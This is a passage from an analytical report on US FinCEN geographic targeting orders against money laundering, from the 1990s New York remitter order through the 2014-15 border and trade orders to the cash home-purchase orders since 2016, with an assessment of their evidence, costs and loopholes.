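The estimate also leaves out the money that came back as small transfers, because it stayed in the companies' totals. The reconstruction above puts that money at about $160 million over seven months. In all, the order pushed roughly $300 million out of large transfers, and the extra seizures equalled 11 to 13 percent of that. Officers therefore probably did not intercept most of the money, but these figures don't show how the rest was divided among small-town remitters, third countries, bank accounts and importers.

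The chairman of the July hearing said more than $2.5 billion in drug money returned to Colombia each year (House Judiciary Committee). The $240 million a year that left the targeted companies was about a tenth of that.

### How much of this the order caused

Nobody set up a comparison group, and a good one would have been hard to find afterwards. Other New York transmitters lost Colombian business too. The displaced money may have moved to transmitters in other cities or into transfers from New York to other countries. Comparing the targeted companies with any of these would mix the order's effect with its side effects.

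The seizure figures are also hard to interpret because the government began searching harder at the same time. Prosecutors had planned the extra enforcement to start with the order, and the city police added a fourth team to their joint smuggling unit at Kennedy Airport. *U.S. to tighten money transfer law*, a wire story archived by the Media Awareness Project, credited the $50 million to "beefed up Customs inspections". Officers who open twice as many suitcases will find more cash even if smugglers are carrying no more than before. The number of seizures per search would help to separate the effect of extra searches from that of increased smuggling, but officials didn't release it.

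The evidence is much better for the transfers themselves. Large transfers collapsed while those under $750 almost doubled. A general crackdown or a bad year for cocaine sales should have reduced both, so it is hard to think of any cause except the new threshold.

Almost all of the numbers come from the agencies that ran the order, often from hearings that Congress had called to praise their work. Few independent assessments exist. GAO's 1998 testimony covered FinCEN's management of its staff, regulations and penalty cases, and did not evaluate the order. Ramasastry's favourable verdict and the newspaper coverage both followed the government's account. Ms. Doe, who used to launder money through remitters, said that the order had been "devastating" for such laundering. Her experience gives her statement some weight, but she was relying on her contacts and was by then cooperating with the government.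 No outside researcher appears to have published an analysis of the underlying transfers.

### Whether moving the money was enough

Officials answered the charge that they had only moved the problem by saying that they wanted the money to move. Kelly compared laundering to a balloon that bulges at one end when someone squeezes the other, and argued that the order had forced traffickers into riskier methods. A senior official told Sanger that the order "didn't cut the money off" but made the cartels move more cash, which was dangerous for them.

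This argument holds up fairly well for smuggled cash. Traffickers had been paying transmitters a fee of about 7 percent. If the extra seizures came out of the missing $140 million, traffickers lost about a quarter of it, or 12 percent if only the cash traced to New York is counted. Either loss would have substantially increased their cost of getting paid.

It works less well for the other routes, because a $700 transfer, a remitter in a small town and a payment to an American exporter give a customs officer nothing to seize. The reconstruction suggests that more money went into small transfers at the same companies than into all the other routes combined. Traffickers could also learn from their losses, and if Bachus was right about the peso brokers, some traffickers had found a safer method than carrying cash within 14 months. The fee brokers charged to take traffickers' cash in New York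 would have been a better measure of success, since it should rise with the risk. Doody said that laundering had become much more expensive over several years, but he credited a long run of arrests and seizures and gave no separate figure for the order.

According to FinCEN, the order had been renewed six times and was still in force in September 1997. It lapsed before the end of the year. FinCEN had warned in May that launderers would probably go back to New York's transmitters once the order expired. The Treasury does not seem to have published figures showing whether they did.

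## The attempt to make the $750 threshold permanent

The Treasury issued its two Dominican orders of September 1997 partly to gather evidence for a national rule it had proposed in May. The rule would have required every money transmitter in the country to report cash transfers abroad of $750 or more, but the Treasury seems never to have adopted it.

The Dominican orders ran for 60 days from 2 September and used the same $750 threshold, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Cracks Down on Remittances to Dominican Republic*. The 15 companies in the New York order had about 3,400 agents and sent more than $500 million a year to the Dominican Republic. Kelly believed a significant part of this was drug money. As with Colombia, the Treasury argued that the local Dominican community was too small to explain the sums, but this time its announcement gave no figures for the number of households,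 their income or the size of an ordinary transfer. Officials had originally based the $750 threshold on the size of transfers to Colombia.

The Treasury does not appear to have published any results from these orders. Kelly expected them to "provide information to develop a permanent rule", but public comments on that rule were due by the end of September, four weeks after the orders began. The reports could have helped FinCEN write the final version, but they came too late for the public to examine before commenting.

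### The proposals of May 1997

President Clinton had asked the Treasury to turn the New York order's benefits into something permanent, according to FinCEN. A targeting order would not do, because it expires. The Treasury instead had to use notice and comment, the procedure by which an agency publishes a proposed rule and considers the public's views before adopting it. On 21 May 1997 it proposed three rules:

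- Registration: money services businesses would register with the Treasury and keep a list of their agents. Congress had ordered this in 1994.
- Suspicious activity reports: money transmitters and businesses dealing in money orders or traveller's cheques would report suspicious transactions of $500 or more, as FinCEN's *Bank Secrecy Act Regulations; Money Services Businesses* (1997) summarised it.
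- The $750 report: transmitters would check photo identification and report cash transfers abroad of $750 to $10,000 within 30 days. Above $10,000 the ordinary currency transaction report would still apply.

FinCEN was inconsistent about how long the $750 reporting requirement would last. Its summary for the public described the rule as applying the New York order nationwide and permanently. But FinCEN's *Proposed Amendments to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations* (1997) said the rule would not necessarily be permanent. The $750 reports would collect information and deter launderers until registration and suspicious activity reports had time to work. The Treasury would then review whether it still needed the $750 reports.

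The text of the rule had no expiry date, however, so it would have stayed in force until the Treasury decided to repeal it.

### Why the whole country and every destination

FinCEN argued that targeting orders were "intended to illuminate, rather than solve, long-term enforcement problems". Investigators had found the same false invoices in Houston as in New York, so FinCEN expected to find corrupt agents elsewhere. It also thought launderers were probably already using transmitters in other cities. FinCEN's director, Stanley Morris, acknowledged that the rule might look too strict for some remote communities, but wanted to apply it evenly so that launderers could not avoid it by moving to another city or state.

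FinCEN applied the same reasoning to destination countries. It warned that a rule on one country would send the money through another, and it thought that singling out a country would be unfair and could breach international agreements.

A national rule would have dealt with both of these escape routes, but it would have done much less about the other main one, splitting money into transfers below $750. FinCEN cited the sharp rise in small transfers as a reason for a broader rule but proposed keeping the same threshold. On the rough reconstruction of the New York figures above, about half the money that left large transfers came back through the same companies in small ones. An agent writing $700 invoices in New York could have continued under the national rule. The $500 minimum for suspicious activity reports was low enough to cover those invoices, but the corrupt agent was often the person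 responsible for noticing them.

The rule also left out banks, some of which sent money for people without accounts. FinCEN had no evidence of similar abuse at banks and pointed out that they were already examined regularly and had to report suspicious transactions. But it asked commenters whether competition or other factors made it necessary to include them.

### What the industry and immigrants stood to lose

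FinCEN expected 300,000 reports a year at a total cost of about $3.4 million. Each report would take 34 minutes and cost about $11. FinCEN admitted that the estimate was "extremely hard to generate", and the number of reports looks low. Transmitters handled about $10.8 billion in 1996, including transfers within the United States. If half of that went abroad in transfers averaging $320, there were about 17 million such transfers, and FinCEN expected reports on fewer than one in 50. That is possible if very few honest customers sent more than $750 and most launderers stopped doing so, as they had in New York. Otherwise the number of reports could have been several times higher.

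Businesses challenged the plan at a public meeting in New York on 28 July 1997. "I haven't seen where the $750 limit has been justified," said David Wittman, who ran compliance at Western Union (Dutt, 1997, *AntiMoneyLaundering Plan Hit*). He also expected significant costs from training and supervising thousands of agents. FinCEN's estimate covered only the time spent on reports and records, and put all other costs to businesses at zero. At the $20 an hour FinCEN used, even one hour of training at each of the 100,000 businesses it expected to cover would have cost $2 million.

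Western Union handled 81 percent of the money that transmitters sent overseas, so a national rule would have put most of the costs on that company. The Treasury had presented evidence against the specialists in Colombian transfers that the New York order singled out, but nothing comparable against Western Union. The $750 threshold had a reasonable basis for Colombian transfers from New York, but Wittman reasonably objected that this did not justify it for the whole country.

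Critics also said that the rules would burden immigrants most. Kelly replied that the average overseas transfer was about $300, far below the threshold. Like Litt's answer to Velázquez, the reply addressed routine remittances but not occasional larger ones. The identification requirement was harsher as a national rule. Under the New York order, a customer without photo identification could still send $1,000 to Colombia through a company the order did not cover, but under the proposal no transmitter in the country could have accepted that transfer.

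The Treasury extended the comment deadline by six weeks and held five public meetings. It received 82 letters about the three proposals, according to FinCEN's *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations* (1999). Of the 60 that discussed registration, only three came from private individuals. FinCEN did not break down the letters about the $750 report in this way, but if the pattern was the same, it heard far more from companies and trade associations than from the people who sent money home.

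### Two rules adopted, one deferred

The Treasury adopted a weaker version of the registration rule on 20 August 1999. It dropped a plan to make busy agents register individually, which had drawn many negative comments, according to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet on MSB Registration Rule*. Companies had until the end of 2001 to register. The Washington Post's *Money Laundering Targeted Rules Create New Registry* (1999) reported that only 5,000 to 8,000 operators would have to register, although the industry had about 160,000 locations. A Western Union spokesman praised officials for having "really listened".

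The rule on suspicious activity reports followed in interim form on 14 March 2000, according to the Civic Research Institute's *Money Laundering, Terrorism and Financial Institutions*. The Treasury had said it would not require the reports until businesses had finished registering.

In August 1999, FinCEN wrote only that it was deferring action on the $750 report and not withdrawing the proposal "at this time". It does not appear to have returned to the proposal. FinCEN's current regulations for money services businesses, *31 CFR Part 1022*, have sections on registration and suspicious transactions but none for a special report on transfers abroad.

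FinCEN gave no specific reason for the deferral, but said it was handling the three rules separately mainly to give the Treasury and the businesses time to build the systems they needed. The simplest explanation is that the $750 report was the most expensive of the three for large companies and the easiest to postpone, since Congress had required registration and banks already filed suspicious activity reports. FinCEN had also changed the registration rule after complaints, so it was willing to make concessions. But officials may just as well have concluded that the other two rules would be enough.

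If so, they gave up the $750 report, which was meant as a stopgap, before its replacements were ready. The New York order had lapsed by the end of 1997, and businesses had until the end of 2001 to register, so for about four years New York's transmitters had neither the lower threshold nor a general duty to report suspicious customers.

### The $250 proposal of 2020

In October 2020, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed cutting the recordkeeping threshold for cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250, and FinCEN proposed the same cut for the Travel Rule. FinCEN argued that criminals were increasingly moving money in small amounts, according to *美國FinCEN與聯準會撤回加密貨幣旅行規則提案 250美元門檻喊卡* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒. The agencies also proposed stating explicitly that the rules covered cryptocurrency.

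The requirement would have been lighter than in 1997, because institutions would not have had to send reports to the government. But the $250 threshold would have covered many more ordinary transfers. The $750 threshold was more than twice the average remittance in 1997, while $250 was below that average even without adjusting for inflation.

The agencies received nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters, according to EconoTimes. Some commenters said the change would burden small institutions and push people sending remittances towards services with less oversight. In 1997 the Treasury had cited such displacement as a reason for a broader rule. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, objected that the agencies had not seriously considered the loss of privacy, 品傳媒 reported. Other commenters wanted the $3,000 threshold raised because it had not changed since 1995.

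When the agencies withdrew the plan in November 2026, they said that the cryptocurrency market and the law had changed since 2020. They would need to consult the public again before trying anything similar. Politics probably mattered too, since FinCEN (2026) had withdrawn two other cryptocurrency proposals a month earlier as part of the Trump administration's "deregulatory agenda".

### Moving from a temporary threshold to a permanent one

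In both cases the agencies collected objections, waited years and then postponed or dropped the proposal. Neither failed because a court struck it down or because the agencies concluded that low thresholds don't work. The Treasury could impose the New York order without asking for public comment, and each renewal had to come within 60 days. Notice and comment had no similar deadline, and every delay helped opponents. By August 1999 the New York order had been over for more than a year and a half, so its results were a weaker argument for acting quickly.

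The evidence was also less persuasive for a broader rule. The case for the New York order concerned 12 companies in one city, but a national rule had to be justified for every transmitter, including those in small towns where nobody had found a problem. Anyone proposing to make a local threshold permanent across the country would need evidence from other places. The Dominican orders might have provided some if the Treasury had published the results before closing the comment period.

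These are only two cases, and only the 1997 proposal followed a targeting order. The 2020 plan had no comparable local trial. FinCEN later based a national rule on its orders on home purchases, and that rule was challenged in court. The New York order also contributed to permanent regulation, since FinCEN presented all three 1997 proposals as lessons from it and adopted two of them. How much the order contributed is uncertain, because Congress had already required registration and the Treasury might have extended suspicious activity reports to transmitters anyway.

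It is unclear how often the Treasury used targeting orders between the end of 1997 and 2014. Few, if any, orders from this period are as well documented as the New York order, which suggests that the Treasury rarely used them. But the ban on disclosure that Congress passed in 1992 allowed the Treasury to keep orders secret, so it may have issued some that were never announced.

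## Orders on trade and cash couriers, 2014 and 2015

According to GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), FinCEN officials counted at least eight targeting orders that law enforcement agencies had requested between 1996 and early 2016. About that many orders are publicly known, and FinCEN issued four of them within a year, starting in the summer of 2014.

| Where | Who had to comply | What triggered the duty | First term | Renewals |
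| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two San Diego border crossings | Armoured cars and cash couriers | Carrying over $10,000 across the border | 11 August 2014 to 7 February 2015 | February and August 2015, the second until 4 February 2016 |
| Los Angeles fashion district | About 2,000 businesses of ten kinds | Receiving over $3,000 in cash | 9 October 2014 to 6 April 2015 | None |
| Five ZIP codes near Miami | About 700 electronics exporters | Receiving over $3,000 in cash | 28 April to 25 October 2015 | Once, until 23 April 2016 |
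| Miami-Dade and Broward counties | Cheque cashers | Cashing a federal tax refund cheque over $1,000 | 3 August 2015 to 30 January 2016 | None known |

FinCEN officials told GAO that the agencies requesting such orders also helped supervise the businesses and evaluate the results. None of those agencies appears to have published an evaluation of these four orders. Most of the evidence comes from press releases, interviews with traders and one prosecution.

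### How the peso exchange works

The Los Angeles and Miami electronics orders targeted the black market peso exchange, which turns drug dollars in the United States into pesos abroad without sending any money across the border. Colombian traffickers were already using it in the 1990s. LAist reported that Mexican cartels needed it more after 2010, when Mexico limited the use of American dollars.

Suppose a trafficker has $100,000 in cash in Los Angeles, and the official exchange rate is 13 pesos to the dollar, so the cash is worth 1,300,000 pesos. The other figures are invented too:

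1. A peso broker agrees to buy the cash for 1,105,000 pesos, payable in Mexico.
2. An importer in Guadalajara has ordered $100,000 worth of jeans from a Los Angeles wholesaler. Instead of buying dollars from a bank, the importer pays the broker 1,235,000 pesos to settle the bill.
3. The broker has a courier take the trafficker's cash to the wholesaler, who marks the bill as paid and ships the jeans.
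4. The broker pays the trafficker 1,105,000 pesos and keeps 130,000. The importer sells the jeans for pesos.

The trafficker has given up 15 percent of the money to get it home. The broker gets two-thirds of that, and the rest goes to the importer, who may not know why the dollars were cheap. In a real case that FinCEN described, front companies in South America bought drug cash in American cities below its market value and sold it to businessmen, who used it to buy goods for export.

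American reporting rules can most easily expose the scheme at the third step. A wholesaler who receives more than $10,000 in cash must file Form 8300, the ordinary cash report for shops and dealers. An accurate form would look odd because the person handing over the cash is not the person who ordered the jeans.

### The Los Angeles raids and the order

On 10 September 2014 about 1,000 officers searched some 75 businesses linked to the fashion district and arrested nine people. ICE's *Large-scale law enforcement effort targets downtown Los Angeles businesses* (2014) put the initial seizures at $65 million or more. By the following April the total was nearly $140 million, including $90 million in cash, according to Apparel News' *Investigators Raise Tally to $140 Million in Fashion District Cartel Money-Laundering Scheme*. Agents found $35 million in boxes in a condominium and $10 million in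 duffel bags at a mansion in Bel-Air. The total seized was less than 1 percent of the $19 billion to $29 billion in drug profits thought to go from the United States to Mexico each year.

The US attorney's office in Los Angeles then asked FinCEN for an order. FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order* (2014) covered ten kinds of business in an area bounded by four streets, among them Santee Street and Central Avenue. The businesses included clothing, shoe, perfume and flower shops, travel agencies, and any store with "Import" or "Export" in its name. The New York order had named 12 companies, but this one applied to any business of the listed kinds in the area.

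For 180 days, these businesses had to file Form 8300 electronically whenever they received more than $3,000 in cash in one transaction, or in related transactions within 24 hours. They could accept the money only if the customer showed photo identification with a current address. A passport alone was not enough, because it does not list a permanent address. The customer also had to give a phone number and state in writing whether they were acting for someone else. If so, the business had to report who had supplied the money and who would receive the goods, with their phone numbers and addresses. In the peso exchange, the supplier of the money and the recipient of the goods are usually different people, so a truthful form would have been much more useful than the customer's name alone.

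The need for a lower threshold is less clear. In the best-documented case, prosecutors accused the owners of a textile company of hiding $2.6 million in drug money in 363 bank deposits, mostly of about $8,800. An undercover agent had brought them about $370,000 of it in four deliveries averaging about $92,500. The $10,000 rule already required a report on deliveries that large. A business willing to ignore that rule could ignore the new one too. The order also left the bank's $10,000 threshold unchanged, so $8,800 deposits still triggered no automatic report.

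The lower threshold made it harder to avoid a report by splitting payments. A broker with $100,000 could previously spread it over ten apparently unrelated purchases of $10,000 at different shops without triggering a report. Under the order, that would take 34 purchases of $3,000 or less. Delivering the order to every business probably helped too, because a shop owner who had received a copy could hardly claim not to know about the reporting rules. Agents delivered about 60 copies by hand and sent the rest by express mail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. tightens scrutiny of fashion district for money laundering* (2014). Prosecutors warned that ignoring the order could lead to a criminal indictment.

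The threshold also covered more legitimate trade than New York's, which officials had set well above the size of an ordinary remittance. In the fashion district, $3,000 bought 200 to 300 pairs of jeans, and jeans wholesaler John Hong told the Los Angeles Times that customers often spent more. FinCEN did not explain in its announcement why it chose $3,000.

### Reports from shops with no compliance staff

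Congress had extended targeting orders to cover non-financial businesses in 2001, and FinCEN applied them in Los Angeles and Miami to traders who had never needed an anti-money-laundering programme, which requires written procedures, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit. A bank under a targeting order can give the new form to staff who already file reports, but a family business selling jeans had to register with FinCEN's electronic filing system, obtain a digital certificate and train its cashiers.

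Form 8300 also had no field for the phone number of the person supplying the money or for the address where the goods were going. The order told businesses to type these into the comments box after set phrases such as "Goods Location", and to add the code "LAGTO2014" so that FinCEN could find the reports. A misspelt phrase or a missing code would make a report harder to find or analyse. FinCEN doesn't appear to have published how many reports it received or how many had errors. I expect the reports were of much lower quality than those from banks, especially since the businesses most involved in laundering had the most reason to leave information out.

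Little is known about compliance either. In March 2022, almost seven years after the Los Angeles order ended, FinCEN fined a perfume business, A&S World Trading, $275,000 for failing to comply with the reporting and recordkeeping requirements. This was FinCEN's first penalty for breaking any targeting order, though prosecutors had won convictions under the New York order in the 1990s. One penalty among 2,000 businesses doesn't show how many of the others complied. Das, Kleiner and Gonzalez (2026), in *How Geographic Targeting Orders have taken center in the US AML toolkit*, quote FinCEN as saying that the case put nonfinancial businesses "on notice", but so long a delay must have weakened the warning.

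### Sales and closures in the fashion district

When the order ended, the prosecutors' spokesman, Thom Mrozek, told Apparel News that there had been a "substantial decline in large cash transactions" in the district, but he gave no figures. The order had taken effect only four weeks after the raids, which would have deterred many such transactions even without it. Nobody seems to have published data that would separate the effect of the order from that of the raids.

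Traders reported losing customers. Kent Smith, who ran the district's business association, said that the order cast "a wider pall" than the raids because it covered so many shops. In September 2015 a few dozen Korean American clothing makers were thinking of moving to El Paso, according to the Los Angeles Times article *The fight to keep Korean businesses in L.A* (2015). They blamed a rising minimum wage, stricter labour enforcement and the loss of Latin American buyers after the raids. The president of their trade association, which represented 1,800 firms, did not expect an exodus.

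A year later most had apparently given up on moving and were trying to survive. Korea Daily's *Fashion District Reaches an All-Time Low in Sales* reported that the association's directory had shrunk from about 1,800 Korean businesses to 1,400 in two years. It said many South American buyers were staying away because of cash reporting. But the $3,000 threshold had expired more than a year earlier. Buyers either did not know this or were avoiding the ordinary $10,000 rule, which sellers may have begun to take more seriously after the raids. Some buyers had also switched to ordering online or directly from China. The order can't explain most of the decline, because clothing manufacturing in the area had been shrinking for 20 years, from more than 104,000 jobs to 45,600.

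Some of the lost sales may have been the kind investigators wanted to stop. Jere Miles, an immigration and customs official, argued that the order would help honest wholesalers. Traffickers were willing to lose money on trade deals, he said, so it was hard to compete with the businesses that dealt with them. In the example above, the importer gets jeans 5 percent cheaper by using drug dollars. Without that discount, the importer might buy fewer jeans or buy them from China. Either way, the wholesaler would lose business, even if they had never known where the cash came from.

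David Shirk, who studied Mexican drug violence at the University of San Diego, predicted that the cartels would quickly move their laundering to another industry or city. Any such move was temporary. Bethencourt reported in *LA Fashion District in New Federal Task Force’s Crosshairs* that, six years after the raids, a senior investigator said illicit finance had largely returned to the district.

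### Armoured cars at the San Diego crossings

Mexico's 2010 rules also created the problem that the San Diego order was meant to address. It became much harder to deposit large amounts of dollars in Mexican banks, so more of the cash came back to the United States by armoured car or courier, according to FinCEN. Anyone carrying more than $10,000 across the border normally has to report it on FinCEN Form 105, but carriers could be exempt when they took cash from a foreign person to a bank. An armoured car company bringing $2 million from a currency exchange house in Tijuana to a bank in San Diego might therefore not have to report it.

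FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order* for the San Ysidro and Otay Mesa crossings kept the $10,000 reporting threshold but suspended the exemption that had let carriers leave some cash shipments unreported. Carriers had to file a separate form for each combination of shipper, receiver, original owner and final recipient, so a carrier moving cash for five customers could no longer report it as one load. The authorities could seize cash that a carrier failed to report properly.

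FinCEN reissued the order in February 2015 (FinCEN 2015). In August it renewed the order and issued a similar one for eight Texas crossings, in force from 17 September 2015 to 15 March 2016 (FinCEN 2015). Before the Texas order took effect, carriers willing to make the journey could have kept the exemption by crossing in Texas. FinCEN did not say whether any had.

The San Diego order led to the only prosecution that FinCEN has publicly credited to data from any of these four orders. The reports led investigators to an armoured car company that was bringing dollars and pesos from Mexican exchange houses and depositing them in the accounts of shell companies. The company's two owners had several other businesses at the same address. Bank records showed $45 million in cash deposits over 15 months, which the owners moved between their companies and then wired to Mexico.

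*FinCEN Reveals That Geographic Targeting Orders Are Generating Meaningful Intelligence*, an article by the law firm Fox Rothschild, identified the likely defendants as Angelica Padilla and Valente Marquez, a married couple from Bonita, near San Diego. They had told banks that they traded in precious metals. Both pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme and received five years' probation. The law firm put the forfeiture at $400,000 and FinCEN at $525,000. Either amount is about 1 percent of the money that passed through the accounts.

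The banks should already have been reporting cash deposits above $10,000, so FinCEN probably had some record of the $45 million under the shell companies' names. The order added where the cash came from and who was meant to receive it. The forms started this case, whereas in New York investigators had learned more from missing reports than from the forms agents filed. FinCEN published the case as part of an awards programme meant partly to show businesses that their reports are useful, so it was picked as a success and doesn't show how useful the reports usually were. The route also carried far more than the $45 million. FinCEN later fined the armoured car company Brink's $37 million over violations that let hundreds of millions of dollars in cash cross the southwestern border for high-risk customers, according to AMLP Forum.

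### Exporters and cheque cashers in South Florida

The Miami electronics order began 22 days after the Los Angeles order ended. It applied the same $3,000 threshold to businesses exporting phones and other electronics from five ZIP codes. FinCEN (2015) said that many of these businesses were being used to turn drug money into goods for sale in South America, but that it issued the order without judging whether they knew. Exporters had to describe the goods on the form and state who would receive them and where. For this order, "currency" included cashier's cheques, traveller's cheques and money orders, as JD Supra explained, so a customer could not avoid a report by turning banknotes into money orders first.

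The sequence fits Shirk's prediction that laundering would move to another city and industry, but FinCEN did not claim that the Miami money had come from Los Angeles. It renewed the Miami order once, in October 2015. It does not appear to have published how many reports were filed, whether cash sales changed or whether anyone was prosecuted as a result.

The cheque-casher order targeted fraudsters who used stolen identities to file false tax returns, then cashed the refund cheques with fake identification. FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order* for Miami-Dade and Broward counties required cheque cashers to copy the customer's identification, take a digital photograph, record a phone number and get the customer's thumbprint on the cheque. They had to keep these records for five years and hand them over on request, but did not have to send FinCEN any reports. A good fake would still get past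 the clerk because it would carry the fraudster's own photograph. The order helped mainly after the real taxpayer complained, when investigators could ask for the photograph and thumbprint.

Cheque cashers were already money services businesses with duties under the Bank Secrecy Act, so this order placed less of a burden on unprepared staff than the orders on jeans shops and phone exporters did. The order was still easy to avoid. A lawyer named Ittleman told the Miami Herald (2015) that FinCEN might be playing "whack-a-mole", since fraudsters could take their refunds on prepaid cards instead of paper cheques. They could also drive north to Palm Beach County, where the order did not apply.

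## Orders on cash purchases of homes since 2016

In January 2016, while the Miami electronics order was still in force, FinCEN announced orders on home purchases in Manhattan and Miami-Dade County. It soon merged them into one order and kept renewing it for ten years, far longer than any other publicly known targeting order. According to GAO, this was the first order that FinCEN issued on its own initiative rather than at the request of law enforcement.

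### Buyers without a lender

Mortgage lenders must run anti-money-laundering programmes and report suspicious activity. Banks had long had these duties, and FinCEN extended them to other mortgage lenders in 2012. When a company buys a home without a mortgage, there is no lender to report suspicious activity. The bank that processes the company's cheque sees its name but, as GAO explained, has difficulty checking who owns the company or where the money came from. Most states also did not ask for the owners' names when a company was set up. People in the property business call these purchases "all-cash", but the buyer can pay by cheque or bank transfer, which does not trigger the report required for cash payments above $10,000.

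Congress had tried to close this gap. The 1988 act that created targeting orders also added people who handle property closings to the Bank Secrecy Act's list of financial institutions. In 2001 Congress required them to set up anti-money-laundering programmes. FinCEN temporarily exempted them in 2002 to study the industry, asked for comments in 2003 and then dropped the matter. The exemption was still in place in 2020.

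The New York Times drew attention to anonymous buyers of expensive homes in a 2015 series, and FinCEN announced its first orders the next January. FinCEN had also reviewed forfeitures. GAO reported that 599 properties, worth just over $147 million in total, were subject to forfeiture for money laundering between 2012 and 2015. Their average value was about $245,000, far below the prices at which the first orders applied. The forfeitures showed that criminals bought property, but they were weak evidence for starting with luxury homes.

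### What the title insurer reports

Title insurance protects a buyer or lender if the buyer turns out not to have clear ownership of the property. FinCEN placed the reporting duty on title insurers because they take part in most American home sales, so the same order could work in many places. By 2020 the order covered only 29 insurers, compared with about 2,000 businesses under the Los Angeles fashion district order. However, title insurers sell most policies through agents and must make sure those agents comply.

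The last version, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Covering TITLE INSURANCE COMPANY* (2025), applied when a company or partnership bought a home at or above the minimum price without a loan from a bank or other lender with anti-money-laundering duties. The title insurer had to file a currency transaction report within 30 days of closing, even if no banknotes had changed hands. The report had to name the buyer, its main representative and each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who directly or indirectly owned at least 25 percent of the buyer. The insurer also had to copy the identity documents of the representative and owners, and keep its records for five years after the order ended.

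Suppose a company buys a $900,000 flat in Miami by wire transfer. Anna owns half of the company, Ben owns 30 percent and Carla owns 20 percent. The insurer reports Anna and Ben as beneficial owners, but not Carla. If five people each owned 20 percent, the insurer would have no beneficial owner to report, but it would still give FinCEN the names of the company and its representative. If Anna persuaded a cousin to buy the flat in his own name, the order would not apply.

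Buyers could also avoid being reported by going without title insurance. GAO cited a Treasury warning that some did so where state law allowed it, or when they bought a unit in a new development with no earlier owners. Insurers told FinCEN that only a small percentage of all sales had no title insurance, but buyers who are hiding money have more reason than most to go without it. FinCEN accepted this gap because covering those sales would have made the order more costly and complicated.

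### How the settings changed

| In force from | Places | Minimum price | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March 2016 | Manhattan and Miami-Dade County | $3 million in Manhattan, $1 million in Miami-Dade | First orders |
| 28 August 2016 | More areas, including San Antonio | Varied by area | Wider coverage |
| 22 September 2017 | Seven metropolitan areas, including Honolulu | Varied by area | Wire transfers added |
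| 21 May 2018 | Confidential | Confidential | FinCEN stopped publishing the terms |
| 17 November 2018 | 12 metropolitan areas | $300,000 | Cryptocurrency added, purchases by trusts dropped |
| November 2019 | Same 12 areas | $300,000 | Publicly traded US companies exempted |
| 10 October 2025 | 59 counties, New York City, Washington, D.C., and four other cities | $300,000, but $50,000 in Baltimore | Last order |

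The first orders covered purchases made at least partly with banknotes, money orders or certain kinds of cheque, but not those paid for entirely by wire transfer, as the National Law Review noted. A buyer could therefore avoid a report on a $5 million flat by wiring the full price, a common way to pay. FinCEN could not close this loophole until Congress widened section 5326 in August 2017. It added wire transfers later that month, in what it called the first use of the widened power. It also added personal and business cheques to stop buyers evading the order.

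The first orders applied to only some title insurers. FinCEN later extended them to all title insurers, partly because it might otherwise miss purchases and partly because customers could have switched to an insurer that asked fewer questions.

In November 2018 FinCEN replaced price thresholds ranging from $500,000 to $3 million with a single threshold of $300,000. Larson (2018) considered this the most significant change because it extended the order beyond the luxury market. According to GAO, FinCEN wanted to find out the extent to which cheaper homes also posed a laundering risk. The new threshold was much closer to the average value of the forfeited properties, though still above it. FinCEN also added areas, partly because law enforcement agencies asked for them. In 2019 it exempted publicly traded companies; investigators could identify the owners of these companies from other filings.

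GAO counted 17 counties and the five New York boroughs under the order in 2020. Later versions added Washington, D.C., parts of Colorado, Connecticut, Maryland and Virginia, and more of Florida, Hawaii, Massachusetts and Texas. The Colorado list had 14 counties, including Denver and ski resort areas. FinCEN's 2025 order did not explain why Baltimore's threshold was much lower than elsewhere. The likely reason is that homes there often sell for less than $300,000, so a threshold at that level would miss many purchases.

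### The secret order of 2018

The public order expired on 20 March 2018. Two months later the trade press learned that a new order had taken effect on 21 May, but FinCEN would not say which areas it covered or whether any order had applied in between. FinCEN refused a freedom of information request for the order's text because publication could help people get around the law, according to The Title Report's *FinCEN keeps GTO details private* (2018).

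The Treasury had given a similar reason for secrecy in 1989. But a title agent has to ask the company for its owners' names, and the company may refuse if the agent can't show it a rule requiring them. The Title Report also warned that closing agents, who arrange the final transfer of a property, might take part in a covered sale without knowing it was covered.

The secrecy ended in November 2018, according to FLTA's *ALTA Advocacy Update*, a notice to Florida title agents. The National Law Review pointed out that some of the terms FinCEN announced then may already have applied under the secret order, so we can't be confident that the $300,000 threshold's effects began in November.

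### Buyers already named in suspicious activity reports

By 15 August 2019 insurers had reported 23,659 purchases. In 8,652 of them, or 37 percent, the buying company, its representative or a beneficial owner had already appeared in a suspicious activity report. FinCEN calculated this share each time it renewed the orders.

The figure is a weak measure of the order's success, because a suspicious activity report records the suspicion of a bank or other institution and does not show that a crime occurred. FinCEN officials told GAO that they were careful about how they described the matches for this reason. The judge who struck down FinCEN's later national rule in March 2026 called the evidence for it, including a similar share, "vague" and "conclusory", according to the law firm Davis Polk.

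The bigger problem is the lack of a comparison. Even honest people give banks more occasions to file reports if they own companies and move millions of dollars. FinCEN needed to know what share of similar buyers, such as companies that bought equally expensive homes with mortgages, were also named in reports. If that share was also 37 percent, investigators would learn little from the fact that a buyer paid without a mortgage.

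Checking several parties to each purchase also raises the share of purchases with a match. If a company, its representative and one owner each had an independent 14 percent chance of appearing in a report, about 36 percent of purchases would have at least one match. In practice the chances are linked, so the effect would be smaller, but a single report about a lawyer who represented 50 buyers could still produce 50 matches.

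It is also unclear whether a successful order should raise or lower the share. Fewer suspicious buyers would appear in the reports if the order scared off launderers, but the share might rise if it exposed more of them. Where FinCEN already had a report on a buyer, the order added the link to a particular home, which is useful but less impressive than finding a new suspect. The purchases without a match may involve suspects whom no bank had noticed.

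In a stricter comparison, the FBI found that nearly 7 percent of the reports named people or companies connected to its ongoing cases. If that share applied to the August 2019 total, it would be about 1,650 purchases. These connections are better evidence that the reports were relevant to investigators, though they don't show that the reports changed the outcomes of the cases. More than half of the cases involved white-collar crimes such as money laundering and bank fraud.

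### GAO's review of how FinCEN ran the order

GAO published its review in July 2020, after FinCEN had publicly renewed the order eight times. GAO's main criticism was that FinCEN had started the order without a detailed plan for running or evaluating it. FinCEN's written procedures were for orders that a law enforcement agency had requested and would help run.

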